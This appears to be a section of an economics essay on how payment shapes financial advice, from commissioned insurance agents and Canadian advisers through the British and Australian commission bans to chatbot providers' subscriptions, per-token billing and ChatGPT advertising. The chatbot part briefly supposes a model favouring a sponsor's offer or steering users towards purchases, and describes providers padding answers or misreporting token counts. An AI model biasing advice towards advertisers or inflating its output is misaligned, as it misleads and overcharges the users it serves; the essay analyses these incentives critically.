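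Agents responded about as much to what customers believed as to what they needed. They were 12 percentage points more likely to include term insurance in the recommendation when the customer stated a need for affordable cover, and 10 points more likely when the customer had heard good things about it. They mostly offered it in addition to whole life rather than in place of it. Agents also went along with a customer's preference for term insurance when whole life suited the customer better and would have paid the agent more. Contradicting a customer can lose the sale, so an agent on commission has a reason to agree even when the customer's beliefs favour the cheaper product.

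One experiment also tested whether mentioning a rival agent improves the advice. Some auditors said they had heard about a product from another agent and might buy from that agent, while others said they had heard about it from a friend. Mentioning a rival had little effect overall, but it made agents 10% more likely to include term insurance in their recommendations to customers who needed it but believed in whole life. In another experiment, auditors who seemed less knowledgeable were more likely to be recommended the wrong product.

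A change in the law provides the best evidence that commissions influenced the agents. From July 2010, India required agents to disclose their commissions on policies linked to the stock market. In audits, agents were much less likely to recommend those policies just after the rule took effect than just before. Instead they recommended whole life policies, which paid higher commissions that they did not have to disclose. Agents who cared only about suitability would have had little reason to switch, though some may have wanted to avoid an awkward conversation about their commissions.

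The Indian experiments had no comparison group of agents on a flat salary, so they cannot measure how much of the bad advice was due to commissions. Agents often told auditors that term premiums would be "wasted" if the customer lived, and some may have believed it.

### Advisers who follow their own advice

One way to tell whether bad advice comes from greed or error is to look at what advisers buy for themselves. Linnainmaa and colleagues did this with records from two Canadian firms for 1999 to 2013, covering 488,263 clients and the personal portfolios of 3,276 advisers. The advisers earned commissions and had no fiduciary duty, the legal duty to put a client's interests first. Clients could not see an adviser's portfolio unless the adviser chose to show it.

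The advisers made much the same costly choices with their own money.

| | Clients | Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Average annual charge of the funds | 2.36% | 2.43% |
| Share of investments in passive funds | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| Annual turnover outside retirement accounts | 34% | 52% |
| Previous year's performance of the funds bought | 60th percentile | 63rd percentile |

The table shows that advisers chased returns slightly more than their clients did, buying funds that had beaten 63% of all funds in the year before. After fees and adjusting for risk, both groups earned about 3 percentage points a year less than they could have earned in passive investments, or about $1,500 a year on a $50,000 account. Before fees, neither group's returns differed measurably from those of the passive investments, so fees account for most of the shortfall.

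Advisers do not seem to buy expensive funds only to persuade clients to do the same. The data include more than 400 advisers who left the profession, and nearly 90% of them kept a portfolio at their old firm. With no clients left to persuade, they still bought expensive, actively managed funds, and they traded more than before. When advisers bought funds that their clients did not hold, those purchases did worse, whereas advisers who were only putting on a show would have chosen better investments. The average adviser would have earned 0.75 percentage points a year more by copying the clients' portfolios exactly.

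The advisers' beliefs also affected their clients. When an adviser died, retired or left, clients usually moved as a group to a new one. Before the move, 1% of a client's purchases matched the new adviser's own trades, and the share rose more than fourfold afterwards. Clients whose advisers had the worst personal results earned 1.6 percentage points a year less than clients whose advisers had the best.

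This is strong evidence that many advisers sincerely believed in what they sold, but it does not show that commissions are harmless. In an earlier draft, *Costly Financial Advice* (2015), the same three economists reported that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. They also caution that advisers at other firms or in other countries may behave differently. They cite Levitt and Syverson's 2008 study of American estate agents, who kept their own homes on the market longer than their clients' homes and sold them for more. Those agents apparently knew how to get a better price but did not make the effort for clients, so changing how they are paid could plausibly improve their work.

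Changing how advisers are paid is less promising for the Canadian advisers. Someone who invests their own money bears the whole result, which amounts to an outcome stake of 1. If an adviser chooses expensive funds with their own money, a contract with a stake of 0.10 will not by itself lead to a better choice for the client. A larger stake gives more weight to what the adviser expects to happen, and here that expectation is wrong. Bans on commission and a fiduciary duty have the same limit, since an adviser who is loyal to the client can still recommend a bad investment.

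Paying advisers a share of their clients' results could still help indirectly, because they would have more money at risk than in their personal accounts and so more reason to check whether active management works. The average adviser in the sample had a personal account of 112,100 Canadian dollars, on which a 3-point shortfall costs about $3,400 a year. Client assets came to roughly $5.8 million per adviser, so an adviser who bore 10% of the same shortfall on those assets would lose about $17,000 a year, five times as much. It is uncertain whether this would be enough to change a belief that survived years of poor personal returns.

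Linnainmaa and colleagues also suggest that a firm that profits from expensive funds may hire people who sincerely believe in them. Changing how the firm is paid might then change whom it hires, even if no adviser changed their mind. They doubt that this explains their data, because the advisers in it were independent franchisees whom the firms barely screened. They propose correcting mistaken beliefs through education or stricter licensing. But regulators would then have to decide what counts as good advice, which would limit investors' choices, and fewer people would qualify as advisers, which could raise the price of advice.

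## Fee-based advice and the bans on commission

Clients can also pay advisers directly, which removes the product maker's payment and the adviser's main reason to prefer one fund over another. Britain banned commission on new retail investment advice from 31 December 2012, and Australia banned most commissions on investments in 2013. The bans gave advisers little new reason to work harder for their clients, however. Critics also blamed the British ban for leaving people with small savings without advice.

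### What the client pays for

An adviser can charge an hourly or flat fee for a single piece of work, a fixed annual retainer for continuing advice, or a percentage of the client's investments. The table compares the three for a client with $250,000 invested, using invented prices.

| Adviser's charge | Investments gain $20,000 | Investments lose $20,000 | Client withdraws $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
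| $200 an hour for ten hours | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Retainer of $2,500 a year | $2,500 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| 1% of assets a year | $2,700 | $2,300 | $1,500 |

The hourly fee and the retainer have an outcome stake of zero. Hourly pay is a kind of volume pay, since an adviser who takes longer earns more. An adviser on a retainer profits most by doing as little as the client will tolerate. The 1% annual fee on assets has a stake of 0.01, or one cent a year for each dollar gained or lost. A dollar gained this year and left invested adds a cent to the fee every year, so the stake grows to about ten cents if the client stays for ten years. Performance fees, which pay the adviser a share of the gains, create much larger stakes.

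The percentage fee is also a form of steering pay, because the adviser earns it only on money that stays invested. Suppose a client has a $100,000 mortgage at 6% and expects investments to return 5%, or 4% after the fee. Paying off the mortgage with $100,000 of the investments would save $6,000 a year in interest and give up $4,000 in returns. The client would be $2,000 a year better off, but the adviser would lose $1,000 a year in fees. Even if the client invested the $2,000 saved, that would add only $20 to the adviser's annual fee. The same conflict arises when a client considers buying a house, giving money to a child or keeping more in the bank.

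### Britain's Retail Distribution Review

Britain's financial regulator launched the Retail Distribution Review in 2006. The resulting rules banned companies that sell investments from paying advisers for recommending them, and required advisers to agree their charges with the client. Advisers also needed higher qualifications, and had to state whether their advice was independent or restricted to certain products or providers. They could still receive commission on earlier sales, so commission declined gradually. The Financial Conduct Authority, which took over as regulator in 2013, reported in its *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) that commission fell from 56% of advisers' revenue in 2013 to 16% in 2019.

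The clearest effect was on what advisers recommended. In the FCA's *Post-implementation review of the Retail Distribution Review* (2014), the consultancy Europe Economics found that sales fell for products that had paid high commissions and rose for those that had paid little or none. The mix changed abruptly around the date of the ban, and other trends, such as the growth of online investment platforms, did not fully explain the change. The Indian insurance agents also switched products when they had to disclose their commissions, and together these changes are good evidence that commissions had influenced recommendations.

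After the ban, product charges fell by at least the amount of the old commissions, but advisers' charges rose for at least some clients. Europe Economics could not tell whether the total cost of investing had changed. By 2019 advisers charged an average of 2.4% of the sum invested for initial advice and 0.8% a year for ongoing advice, and the investments cost another 1.1% a year. At those rates, a client with £50,000 paid about £1,200 at the start and £950 a year.

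Making the price visible did not create much price competition. More than 80% of ongoing services charged exactly 0.5%, 0.75% or 1% a year, and the FCA found no noticeable difference between what clients got for 0.5% and for 1%. On £150,000, those two fees are £750 and £1,500 a year. Many clients did not know what they were paying, and they judged the advice by how their investments had performed, which depends largely on the markets.

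Advisers who could no longer earn commission also had a reason to sell ongoing advice. Firms that offered both one-off and ongoing advice put more than 90% of new clients on the ongoing service. Most firms said clients chose this themselves, but the FCA suspected it was often the default. Firms expected most of these clients to stay for over ten years, and typically lost fewer than 5% a year to rivals.

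It is less clear whether the advice itself improved. The FCA reviewed advice in 2016 and judged 93.1% of cases suitable. That share is high, but the FCA does not compare it with a figure from before the ban, and the higher qualifications could also have contributed.

### Advisers paid only if the client says yes

The ban also left in place a type of client payment that can steer advice. Europe Economics found that most firms had moved to contingent charging, under which clients pay only if they go ahead with the investment. An adviser who charges 2.4% earns £240 if a client invests £10,000, and nothing for advising the client to leave the money in savings.

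This conflict was most serious in advice about pensions. A defined benefit pension guarantees an income for life. Since 2015, anyone who wants to exchange one worth more than £30,000 for a pot of investments has had to take advice first. Financial Reporter's *New DB transfer data shows 'dramatic impact' of adviser charging structures* reports that 68.25% of clients transferred when their adviser charged only for a transfer, compared with 27.97% when the fee did not depend on the decision. Part of the gap may be because people who had already decided to transfer chose advisers who charged only for a transfer.

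In October 2020 the FCA banned contingent charging for defined benefit (DB) pension transfers, except for clients in certain personal circumstances. Advisers now have to charge the same whether or not they recommend a transfer. The number of transfers fell from 32,452 a year to 3,981 in 2023–24, according to Financial Planning Today's *FCA DB transfers fell after contingent charging ban*. In *Our ban on contingent charging and other remedies in 2020*, FCA economists Bridger, Capuano and Finlayson (2025) caution that stricter supervision, lower transfer values and more expensive insurance for advisers also reduced the market. They estimate that the ban led 195 firms to stop giving this advice by September 2022, but call the evidence inconclusive.

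The FCA had expected fees to fall by £2,500 to £3,500 for clients who transferred. Instead, the average fee for clients advised to transfer was £7,100 at the end of the study, slightly more than before the ban. Bridger and colleagues did not measure how suitable the advice was because that would have cost too much, so it isn't known how many of the people who no longer transfer are better off.

Contingent charging had one benefit for clients. Many of those advised to keep their pension paid nothing, and in effect the clients who transferred paid for their advice. After the ban, fees rose for people advised not to transfer. The FCA also introduced a shorter and cheaper service called abridged advice. Clients whose abridged advice was not to transfer paid £600 to £900 on average, and many people got the service free.

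An adviser who charges the same initial fee either way can still earn more if the client transfers. If a client transfers £300,000 and the adviser then charges 0.8% a year to look after it, the adviser earns £2,400 a year. Over a 25-year retirement, that comes to £60,000 if the pot keeps its value, more than eight times the initial fee.

### Australia and the fees for no service

Australia's Future of Financial Advice (FOFA) reforms became compulsory in July 2013. They banned most commissions on new investment products and required advisers to act in their clients' best interests, but commissions on life insurance and many older investments continued. The trade publication ifa described the British rules as "FOFA-like" in *UK advisers get regulatory report card* (2013).

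Many Australian clients were paying for ongoing advice they never received. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the financial regulator, began examining the largest advice businesses in 2015 and reported widespread failures in October 2016. Advisers had not provided the services, and their firms had not made sure the work was done. Some product makers had kept collecting advice fees from customers who no longer had an adviser. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry led by the former judge Kenneth Hayne, later made these "fees for no service" one of its main subjects.

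In October 2017 the companies expected to refund A$219.5 million, according to ASIC's *Update on financial advice institutions' fees for no service refund programs* (2017). By the end of 2022 they had paid or offered twenty times as much. The table shows the totals from ASIC (2023), next to the compensation for advice that broke legal standards.

| Institution | Fees for no service | Customers | Advice that broke legal standards |
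|---|---|---|---|
| National Australia Bank | A$1,380 million | 799,990 | A$115 million |
| Commonwealth Bank | A$1,116 million | 250,298 | A$9 million |
| Westpac | A$970 million | 119,080 | A$59 million |
| AMP | A$637 million | 340,573 | A$43 million |
| ANZ | A$309 million | 79,643 | A$45 million |
| Macquarie | A$5 million | 1,105 | separate scheme |
| Total | A$4,416 million | 1,590,689 | A$270 million |

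Customers who paid for services they didn't receive got about A$2,800 each in compensation on average, and those who received bad advice got about A$22,600, though some customers are counted more than once. The companies paid sixteen times as much in total for missing services as for bad advice. This ratio is not a reliable measure of relative harm, because missing services are easier to identify. A firm's records can show that nobody contacted a client, but someone has to study each case to tell whether the advice was bad.

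Some of these fees dated from before 2013, so the ban on commission did not create the problem. But it did little to solve it, because advisers' fees continued whether or not anyone did the work. Some advisers had many hundreds of clients, more than they could monitor or advise each year. According to a written question put to ASIC in the Parliament of Australia, the regulator said that advisers had often "inherited" these clients, and the fees they paid, from colleagues who had left.

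A percentage fee gives an adviser some reason to look after clients, but the adviser's share of any gain is small compared with the cost of the work. One British firm told the FCA that technology could cut the preparation for a client's regular review from six hours to 45 minutes. Suppose an hour of the adviser's time costs £100, the fee is 0.8% a year and the client will stay for ten years, so the adviser eventually receives about 8% of any gain. The six-hour review costs £600, which the adviser recovers only if it makes the client £7,500 richer. The shorter one costs £75 and needs a gain of about £940. Even then, an adviser whose clients don't notice a missing review can earn nearly the same by skipping it.

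ASIC still considered fees for no service a problem in February 2024 (Dew, 2024, *ASIC confirms fees for no service still problematic issue*), although refunds on this scale should make firms more careful about charging fees they haven't earned.

### Free and unbiased advice in Germany

Removing conflicts of interest also does little for people who don't want advice or don't follow it. *Is Unbiased Financial Advice to Retail Investors Sufficient?* (Bhattacharya, Hackethal and colleagues, 2012) describes how one of Germany's largest brokers offered free advice to about 8,000 randomly chosen active customers. The broker wrote to them in 2009 and phoned those who did not reply. The recommendations came from a computer program that did not push products with high commissions and spread a customer's money more widely. For example, it would have cut the average share of German stocks from 52% to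 31%.

Roughly 400 customers accepted, only about 5% of the total. Most of them did not follow the recommendations at all, according to the research team's summary, *Good Financial Advice* (2011). More than a third bought investments that the program had not recommended or sold ones it had recommended keeping. Some customers may have found it too much trouble to follow the advice in full, which would have meant replacing 75% of the average portfolio, although they had already been replacing about 70% of their portfolios each year.

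Customers who followed the advice ended up with better-diversified portfolios. Those who accepted the advice but ignored it would have gained even more by following it, and the least financially sophisticated investors had the most to gain. However, the people who accepted tended to be older, wealthier and more experienced, and customers whose investments had done worst were less likely to accept. As a result, the offer improved portfolios very little overall.

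The participants were active customers of a broker, and many probably preferred to make their own decisions. People who have never invested might respond differently. Still, the experiment is strong evidence that an honest adviser who charges nothing won't necessarily reach the people who need help. A seller on commission at least has a reason to keep trying to persuade them, though the product may not always be right for them.

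### Whether bans leave poorer clients without advice

The main objection to banning commission is that people with small savings then go without advice. British firms told the FCA that taking on a new client costs around £1,000, mostly to gather facts about the client's finances. At the average initial charge of 2.4%, a client has to invest nearly £42,000 to cover that. In 2019, 40% of firms had a formal minimum for new clients, and the average client had over £150,000. Most people without an adviser who would consider paying for advice expected to pay no more than £250, however much they were investing.

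Commission would not necessarily make small clients more profitable, though. On the Canadian terms described earlier, an adviser would get £500 for a £10,000 sale and £50 a year after that, taking ten years to recover £1,000. At average British fees, the adviser would get £240 and then £80 a year, taking nine and a half years. Both figures leave out the cost of serving the client later. The main difference is that the British client sees the fee and can refuse it, while a client under commission pays through the product's charges, often without realising.

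It is debatable whether clients who refuse to pay for advice lose anything. The FCA suggested in 2014 that many people with little to invest may be right to decide that advice isn't worth its true cost. But some of them never invest. In an illustration used in FCA research, £10,000 kept in cash from 2008 to 2018 grew to £11,720, while the same sum invested grew to £21,905. If the second figure is before charges, an initial fee of 2.4% and annual charges of 1.9% would have reduced it to about £17,900. Even expensive advice could therefore have left a cautious saver about £6,200 better off, although investments did well in that decade and savers can't count on such returns.

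Automated services, which use an algorithm to recommend investments based on clients' answers to online questions, cost about 0.8% a year in total in 2019. At that price the saver would have done better still, ending up with about £20,300. But only 1.3% of British adults had used one in the previous year, and most of the users were confident investors who could have afforded a human adviser.

The ban does not appear to have caused a lasting collapse in the supply of advice. The Association of Professional Financial Advisers, a trade body, complained of a fall in the number of advisers (APFA (2014)), but there were 36,401 by the end of 2019, compared with an estimated 35,000 in 2012. In surveys, the number of people who had received advice in the past year rose from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million in 2020. The first survey began almost four years after the ban, so the surveys miss its early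 effects, and the number of advisers does not show whom they serve.

Europe Economics thought the ban had probably increased the number of people who were unwilling to pay the full price once they saw it, and the number whom firms no longer wanted as clients. It judged both increases small, partly because other advisers took on the clients whom some firms had dropped. It also noted that banks had closed many of their advice services around that time. Bank advisers had been good at persuading people who would not have thought of investing to do so. The banks had several reasons for leaving, so it is unclear how much of this loss the ban caused. In 2020 the FCA attributed the remaining regulatory barriers to uncertainty about where general guidance ends and regulated advice begins, not to the ban.

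The ban seems to have made an existing shortage of advice somewhat worse, mainly for people who would invest only if a salesperson approached them. The shortage is large in any case. Only 9% of adults received regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, and the FCA's *Supporting consumers' pensions and investment decisions* (2025) estimates that 23 million people are poorly served.

That document sets out a new service called targeted support, which firms have been able to offer since 6 April 2026. A firm groups customers with similar needs and prepares a suggestion that suits the group. For instance, a bank might suggest an investment fund to customers who have kept more than £20,000 in cash for over a year, have no expensive debts and won't need the money soon. The bank does not have to examine each customer's finances in full, which avoids much of the £1,000 cost. But it must not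 make the suggestion to a customer if it has reason to think the fund is unsuitable for them. It can also approach customers first, which may reach people who would never look for an adviser.

Targeted support brings back some of the conflict that the commission ban removed. Outside companies may not pay commission for it, but the FCA proposed letting firms offer it free and recover the cost from their other income. Suppose a bank suggests its own fund, which charges 0.6% a year. The bank earns £60 a year from a customer who moves £10,000 into that fund, but nothing from one who buys a rival's. Seven firms and organisations told the FCA that this kind of funding could undermine the transparency that the 2012 rules established. Firms must tell customers if they considered only their own products, but the FCA dropped a proposed requirement to make sure customers understand how the firm earns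 money from the service.

A suitable but slightly expensive fund may still be an improvement for someone who would otherwise keep everything in cash for decades, but it is a loss for someone who would have found a cheaper fund alone. The overall effect of targeted support depends on which of these people it attracts. The service has started slowly. The FCA expected about 96 firms to offer it, but Panayi reports in *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* that after the launch, 13 had applied and seven had permission, including Aviva, Vanguard and the online bank Monzo.

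## What chatbot providers are paid for

Chatbots now give advice to many people who would never pay a financial adviser. ChatGPT alone had 1.2 billion weekly users in October 2026, according to OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). In *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), OpenAI lists its sources of income as advertising, consumer subscriptions, products for businesses, and an API, which lets other companies' software use its models. None of these payments depends directly on whether the advice works.

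### Subscriptions

A subscriber to ChatGPT Go, the cheapest paid plan, pays $8 a month in the United States however many questions they ask. OpenAI pays for the computing power behind each answer, so it makes less profit on subscribers to this plan who ask more questions. If an answer costs one cent, OpenAI keeps $7 from a subscriber who asks 100 questions a month and $2 from one who asks 600. The provider gains most by keeping people subscribed and making each answer cheap to produce.

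Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, warn that subscriptions can reward a provider for accepting lower quality to save money. They point to Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed a decline in its performance on complex tasks to two design changes. The model now set its own thinking time, and its default effort setting had moved to the middle of the range. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen interpret the changes as increasing profit while giving users worse results. But the changes were also meant to make answers faster, which many users want, so saving money may not have been the main motive.

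In October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but only a reported 35 million, or about 4%, paid for the Plus or Pro plans, according to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*. Answering everyone else's questions cost OpenAI money and brought in little.

### Payment per token

Software developers and businesses often pay by volume, at a set price per token. At $20 per million tokens, a 500-token answer costs one cent and a 1,500-token answer costs three, even if the extra thousand tokens are padding. A customer who asks again because the first answer failed pays for both answers, so the provider can earn slightly more when its work is bad.

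The customer also has to trust the provider's token count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same text can correspond to different numbers of tokens. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could bill for four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the customer would see the same word.

One remedy would be to make providers disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, so that customers could dispute an implausible count. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the highest plausible count is then computationally intractable in general, but they also showed that a provider can overcharge without finding it. Their simple method splits a few tokens, checks whether the result is still plausible, and bills honestly if it isn't. In a test with 600 prompts and a small Llama model,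 this overcharged customers by up to 11.2% when the model could choose from a wide range of tokens, and by up to 0.28% with a narrower range. The method worked at settings that make output more random, which are commonly used for creative writing.

Competition might make this worse. A dishonest provider could advertise a price 20% below a rival's and report 25% more tokens. It would earn the same from each answer and attract customers who compare prices.

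Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character instead:

price = number of characters × price per character

They proved that, among prices that add up token by token, only those based on characters remove the incentive to misreport how text is split into tokens. If tokens average four characters, $20 per million tokens becomes $5 per million characters, and "Damascus" costs the same however the provider divides it. The provider's profit would vary from answer to answer, because its costs would still depend on tokens. Providers could also still earn more by padding answers, since longer answers would cost more.

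Hidden text is harder to check. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers may bill for all of it while showing only a summary. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests three methods for auditing such bills. A dishonest provider could inflate the count of hidden tokens by an average of 1,469% without being detected by the weakest method, turning a $100 bill into $1,569. Even when the customer could see all the reasoning, the provider could over-report by about 51%.

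*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes that providers give a trusted outside auditor information about how the model produced its text. Hoque and colleagues object that an audit is only as reliable as its evidence, and the provider supplied that evidence in the methods they tested. They recommend evidence the provider does not control, for instance from a third party that reruns the same request.

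A provider can also count honestly but secretly make the model write more. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tried five ways of doing this, such as adding a hidden instruction to each request. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. To detect this, they sent each question twice, once with an added prompt that encourages a longer answer. A model already padding its answers has little room to lengthen them further. In tests on four models, this method detected padding 85.1% of the time, with a false alarm rate below 2%.

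Chen and colleagues then tested 15 real services and flagged seven. A 2% false alarm rate would produce, on average, less than one false alarm among 15 services, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But a company that only wanted thorough answers could have given its model similar instructions, so the results do not prove an intent to overcharge. Chen and colleagues also cite audits of companies that resell access to models. The audits found billing errors of up to 62.8% and sellers that had quietly replaced models with others. Customers of these resellers seem to have good reason to check their bills, but the evidence against the companies that build the models is weaker.

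### Advertising in ChatGPT

In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and "a last resort", as Localogy's *Ads Arrive in ChatGPT* (2026) recalls. Fifteen months later, the company announced that it would test ads on the free and Go plans. OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) sets out five principles:

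- Advertising supports OpenAI's mission by making AI more accessible.
- Ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, and they are always separate and clearly labelled.
- Advertisers do not see users' conversations, and OpenAI never sells them users' data.
- Users can turn off personalised ads, and an ad-free option will always exist.
- OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue.

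OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By late March the ads were earning money at a rate of $100 million a year and had reached fewer than a fifth of eligible users, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is hiring ad-tech firms to make ChatGPT ads talk back* (2026). On 31 August, OpenAI announced an annual rate of $1 billion. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, later put the rate at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). These rates scale up revenue from a short period to a full year, so the last one may reflect a shopping peak.

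At $3 billion a year, ads earn OpenAI about $2.50 per weekly user, compared with $96 from a Go subscription. Many weekly users see no ads, so OpenAI earns more than $2.50 on average from each user who does.

### How ChatGPT selects an ad

*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises OpenAI's October 2026 description of how ads are chosen for ChatGPT. Suppose a user asks where to keep $10,000. The advertising system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations of its content, and uses them to find ads that might match. A language model trained for this task interprets the conversation and selects candidate ads. Other checks estimate how relevant and engaging each ad is, apply the advertiser's targeting and budget, and enforce OpenAI's policies. An auction then determines the price and placement. After a last check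 for unsuitable ads, the winning ad appears below ChatGPT's answer, with a neutral introduction written by another model.

Advertisers pay for views or clicks, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The company suggests that those who pay by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. It uses a second-price auction weighted by relevance. In the usual form of this auction, each bid is multiplied by a relevance score, and the highest result wins. If a broker bids $5 a click with a score of 0.5, and a savings bank bids $4 with a score of 0.9, the bank wins by 3.6 to 2.5. It pays the lowest price that would still have won, which is 2.5 ÷ 0.9, or $2.78.

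Advertisers can also ask the system to find people who are likely to buy. When one of them places an order or signs up for a trial, a tracking pixel (a small script on the advertiser's website) reports it to OpenAI, as i-SCOOP explains. None of the events i-SCOOP lists shows whether the customer was happy with the purchase. Advertisers billed by the click still pay for the click rather than the sale, but will probably bid more if clicks lead to sales.

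Payment by the view is volume pay and payment by the click is steering pay, but both reward conversations that lead to purchases. Suppose 1,000 people ask ChatGPT which investment platform to use, and OpenAI earns $3 for each click on an ad. If 2% of them click, OpenAI earns $60. If ChatGPT convinces most of them that their present arrangement is fine and only 0.5% click, it earns $15. Advertising can therefore reward answers that encourage people to keep shopping, even if no answer favours a sponsor.

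Andrew Frank, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Digiday that the real challenge is "what advertising looks like in an advice system". That question will be harder to answer if ads start to resemble advice. The Next Web reported in April that OpenAI was working with Smartly, an advertising technology company, on ads that respond to the user. People can learn from a label that such an ad comes from a seller, but not whether the ad's answers are good advice.

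### Which promises outsiders can check

OpenAI says its advertising services, models and code are separate from the system that writes answers. If so, an advertiser's bid cannot directly change an answer during a conversation. This matters because a model given a sponsor's offer while writing an answer might favour it, a possibility researchers have tested. But the separation does not limit how OpenAI trains the answering model or redesigns the product later.

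| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Ads do not influence answers | Whether answers about a company change when it starts advertising | Whether training subtly favours advertisers or shopping |
| Ads are separate and labelled | The position and label of each ad they see | Almost nothing |
| Advertisers do not see conversations | What data advertisers receive | How OpenAI itself uses the conversations |
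| Users control their data and can avoid ads | The settings and the ad-free plans | Whether OpenAI stops using data that a user has deleted |
| No optimising for time spent | Almost nothing | The targets OpenAI sets for its staff and models |

*OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that labels are not enough, because users cannot see whether training has biased an answer towards a product. Comparing many answers could expose a large bias towards advertisers, but a small one would be hard to distinguish from normal variation. An answer may also favour an advertiser's product because it is better.

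OpenAI could keep its promise about time spent and still try to increase the number of questions, return visits or clicks.

OpenAI considers the early results encouraging. In a March update to *Testarea reclamelor în ChatGPT* (2026), the Romanian edition of its announcement of the test, it reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few users dismissed the ads. But trust is a poor measure of advice that users can't judge. Someone who has bought an overpriced fund may trust the chatbot as much as before.

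Outsiders have begun to study ChatGPT's ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) discusses a large-scale analysis of who sees them. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* (2026) reports that ads also appeared in conversations they had little to do with. According to *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot* (Rijo, 2026), a selected group of advertisers can use an outside firm to measure whether their ads appear next to suitable content. These brand safety checks protect the advertiser's reputation and are not designed to test whether the answer above the ad is sound.

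OpenAI has already changed some of its detailed rules on ads. At first it kept ads away from sensitive or regulated topics such as health and politics. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reports that by August OpenAI allowed some health and finance ads and had changed its rules four times since March. OpenAI did not break its five principles, because the exclusion was not one of them and applied only to the test. But ads can now appear next to some of the questions on which bad advice does the most harm.

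*Advertising Will Change AI* (dfewer, 2026), a critique on the website of the Canadian legal clinic CIPPIC, argues that OpenAI has not committed itself to keeping its principles. This goes too far, because the company has said that independent answers "will always remain true" of ChatGPT and that it will always offer a way to avoid ads. The critique is stronger on verification, where dfewer asks how OpenAI audits the independence of its answers and calls for laws that require separate systems and independent audits.

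### Commissions on purchases

A provider could also take a percentage of what users buy. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* includes ecommerce among OpenAI's sources of revenue, but OpenAI's own list from August 2026 has no separate entry for it.

A commission gives the provider a stronger reason to steer users than a payment per click does, because the provider earns money only if the user buys, and earns more if the purchase is expensive. At an assumed rate of 2%, a $5,000 purchase earns the provider $100, a $500 purchase earns $10, and advice to keep using the old product earns nothing.

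A commission can also give the provider a small stake in a good result. If the seller takes back the commission when the user returns the product, the provider loses two cents for each dollar refunded, an outcome stake of 0.02. This stake covers only mistakes that the user notices within the return period, so it would do little for someone who buys the wrong insurance policy and finds out ten years later.

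### Providers that refuse advertising

Anthropic has promised to keep its chatbot, Claude, free of ads, and ran a Super Bowl commercial in February 2026 that criticised ads in AI. It argues that advertising would create an incentive to pursue a sale when the user wants help. Perplexity, an AI search company, tried ads but dropped them because it considered them too great a risk to users' trust.

Refusing ads removes one payment for steering users, but it does not make the provider's income depend on its users' results. Anthropic gives up less by refusing ads than a company with hundreds of millions of free users would, because it earns most of its revenue from businesses. It still earns more from longer answers when it charges by the token, and keeps more of each subscription when answers cost less to produce. A refusal can also be temporary, as Altman's change of mind shows. For people who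 can't afford a subscription, the alternative to a chatbot with ads may be one with tighter limits, or none at all. OpenAI makes this argument for its own ads, and lets free users turn them off in exchange for fewer messages a day.

### Whether the fear of losing users is enough

The main defence of all these arrangements is that disappointed users leave, so a provider that wants to keep its income has to care about users' results. OpenAI's behaviour offers some support for this, since the company was apparently willing to delay new income to protect the quality of its product. PPC Land reported that on 2 December 2025 OpenAI declared a "code red", directed its resources towards improving ChatGPT's core functions, and postponed advertising and other projects.

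The strength of this incentive depends on three numbers:

outcome stake = future margin × chance of leaving ÷ user's loss

The future margin is what the provider would have earned from the user after costs. Suppose a subscriber loses $5,000 by following a chatbot's advice, the provider expects to earn another $200 from that subscriber, and one user in ten blames the chatbot and cancels. The provider's expected cost is $20. Its outcome stake is therefore 0.004, or 0.4 cents for each dollar the subscriber loses. These numbers are invented, and the table shows other values.

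| Situation | Future margin | Chance of leaving | User's loss | Provider's expected loss | Outcome stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscriber | $200 | 10% | $5,000 | $20 | 0.004 |
| Subscriber who is certain to leave | $200 | 100% | $5,000 | $200 | 0.04 |
| Subscriber who would take four others along | $1,000 | 10% | $5,000 | $100 | 0.02 |
| Free user who sees ads | $10 | 10% | $5,000 | $1 | 0.0002 |
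| Subscriber with a small loss | $200 | 10% | $50 | $20 | 0.4 |
| Large business customer | $100,000 | 30% | $50,000 | $30,000 | 0.6 |

Reputation gives the provider the least reason, relative to their size, to prevent the largest losses. A subscriber is worth $200 to the provider whether the subscriber loses $50 or $5,000. Even if every subscriber who lost $5,000 left, the provider would lose only four cents for each dollar those subscribers lost.

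A small stake can still matter if more careful advice costs the provider little. Suppose such advice lowers the chance of the $5,000 loss from 40% to 35%. This is worth $250 to the user, but only $1 to the provider if the user subscribes, and five cents if the user is on the free plan. A human adviser could hardly do any useful work for $1. A chatbot might run an extra check for a few cents, so even a weak incentive could lead an AI provider to take cheap precautions.

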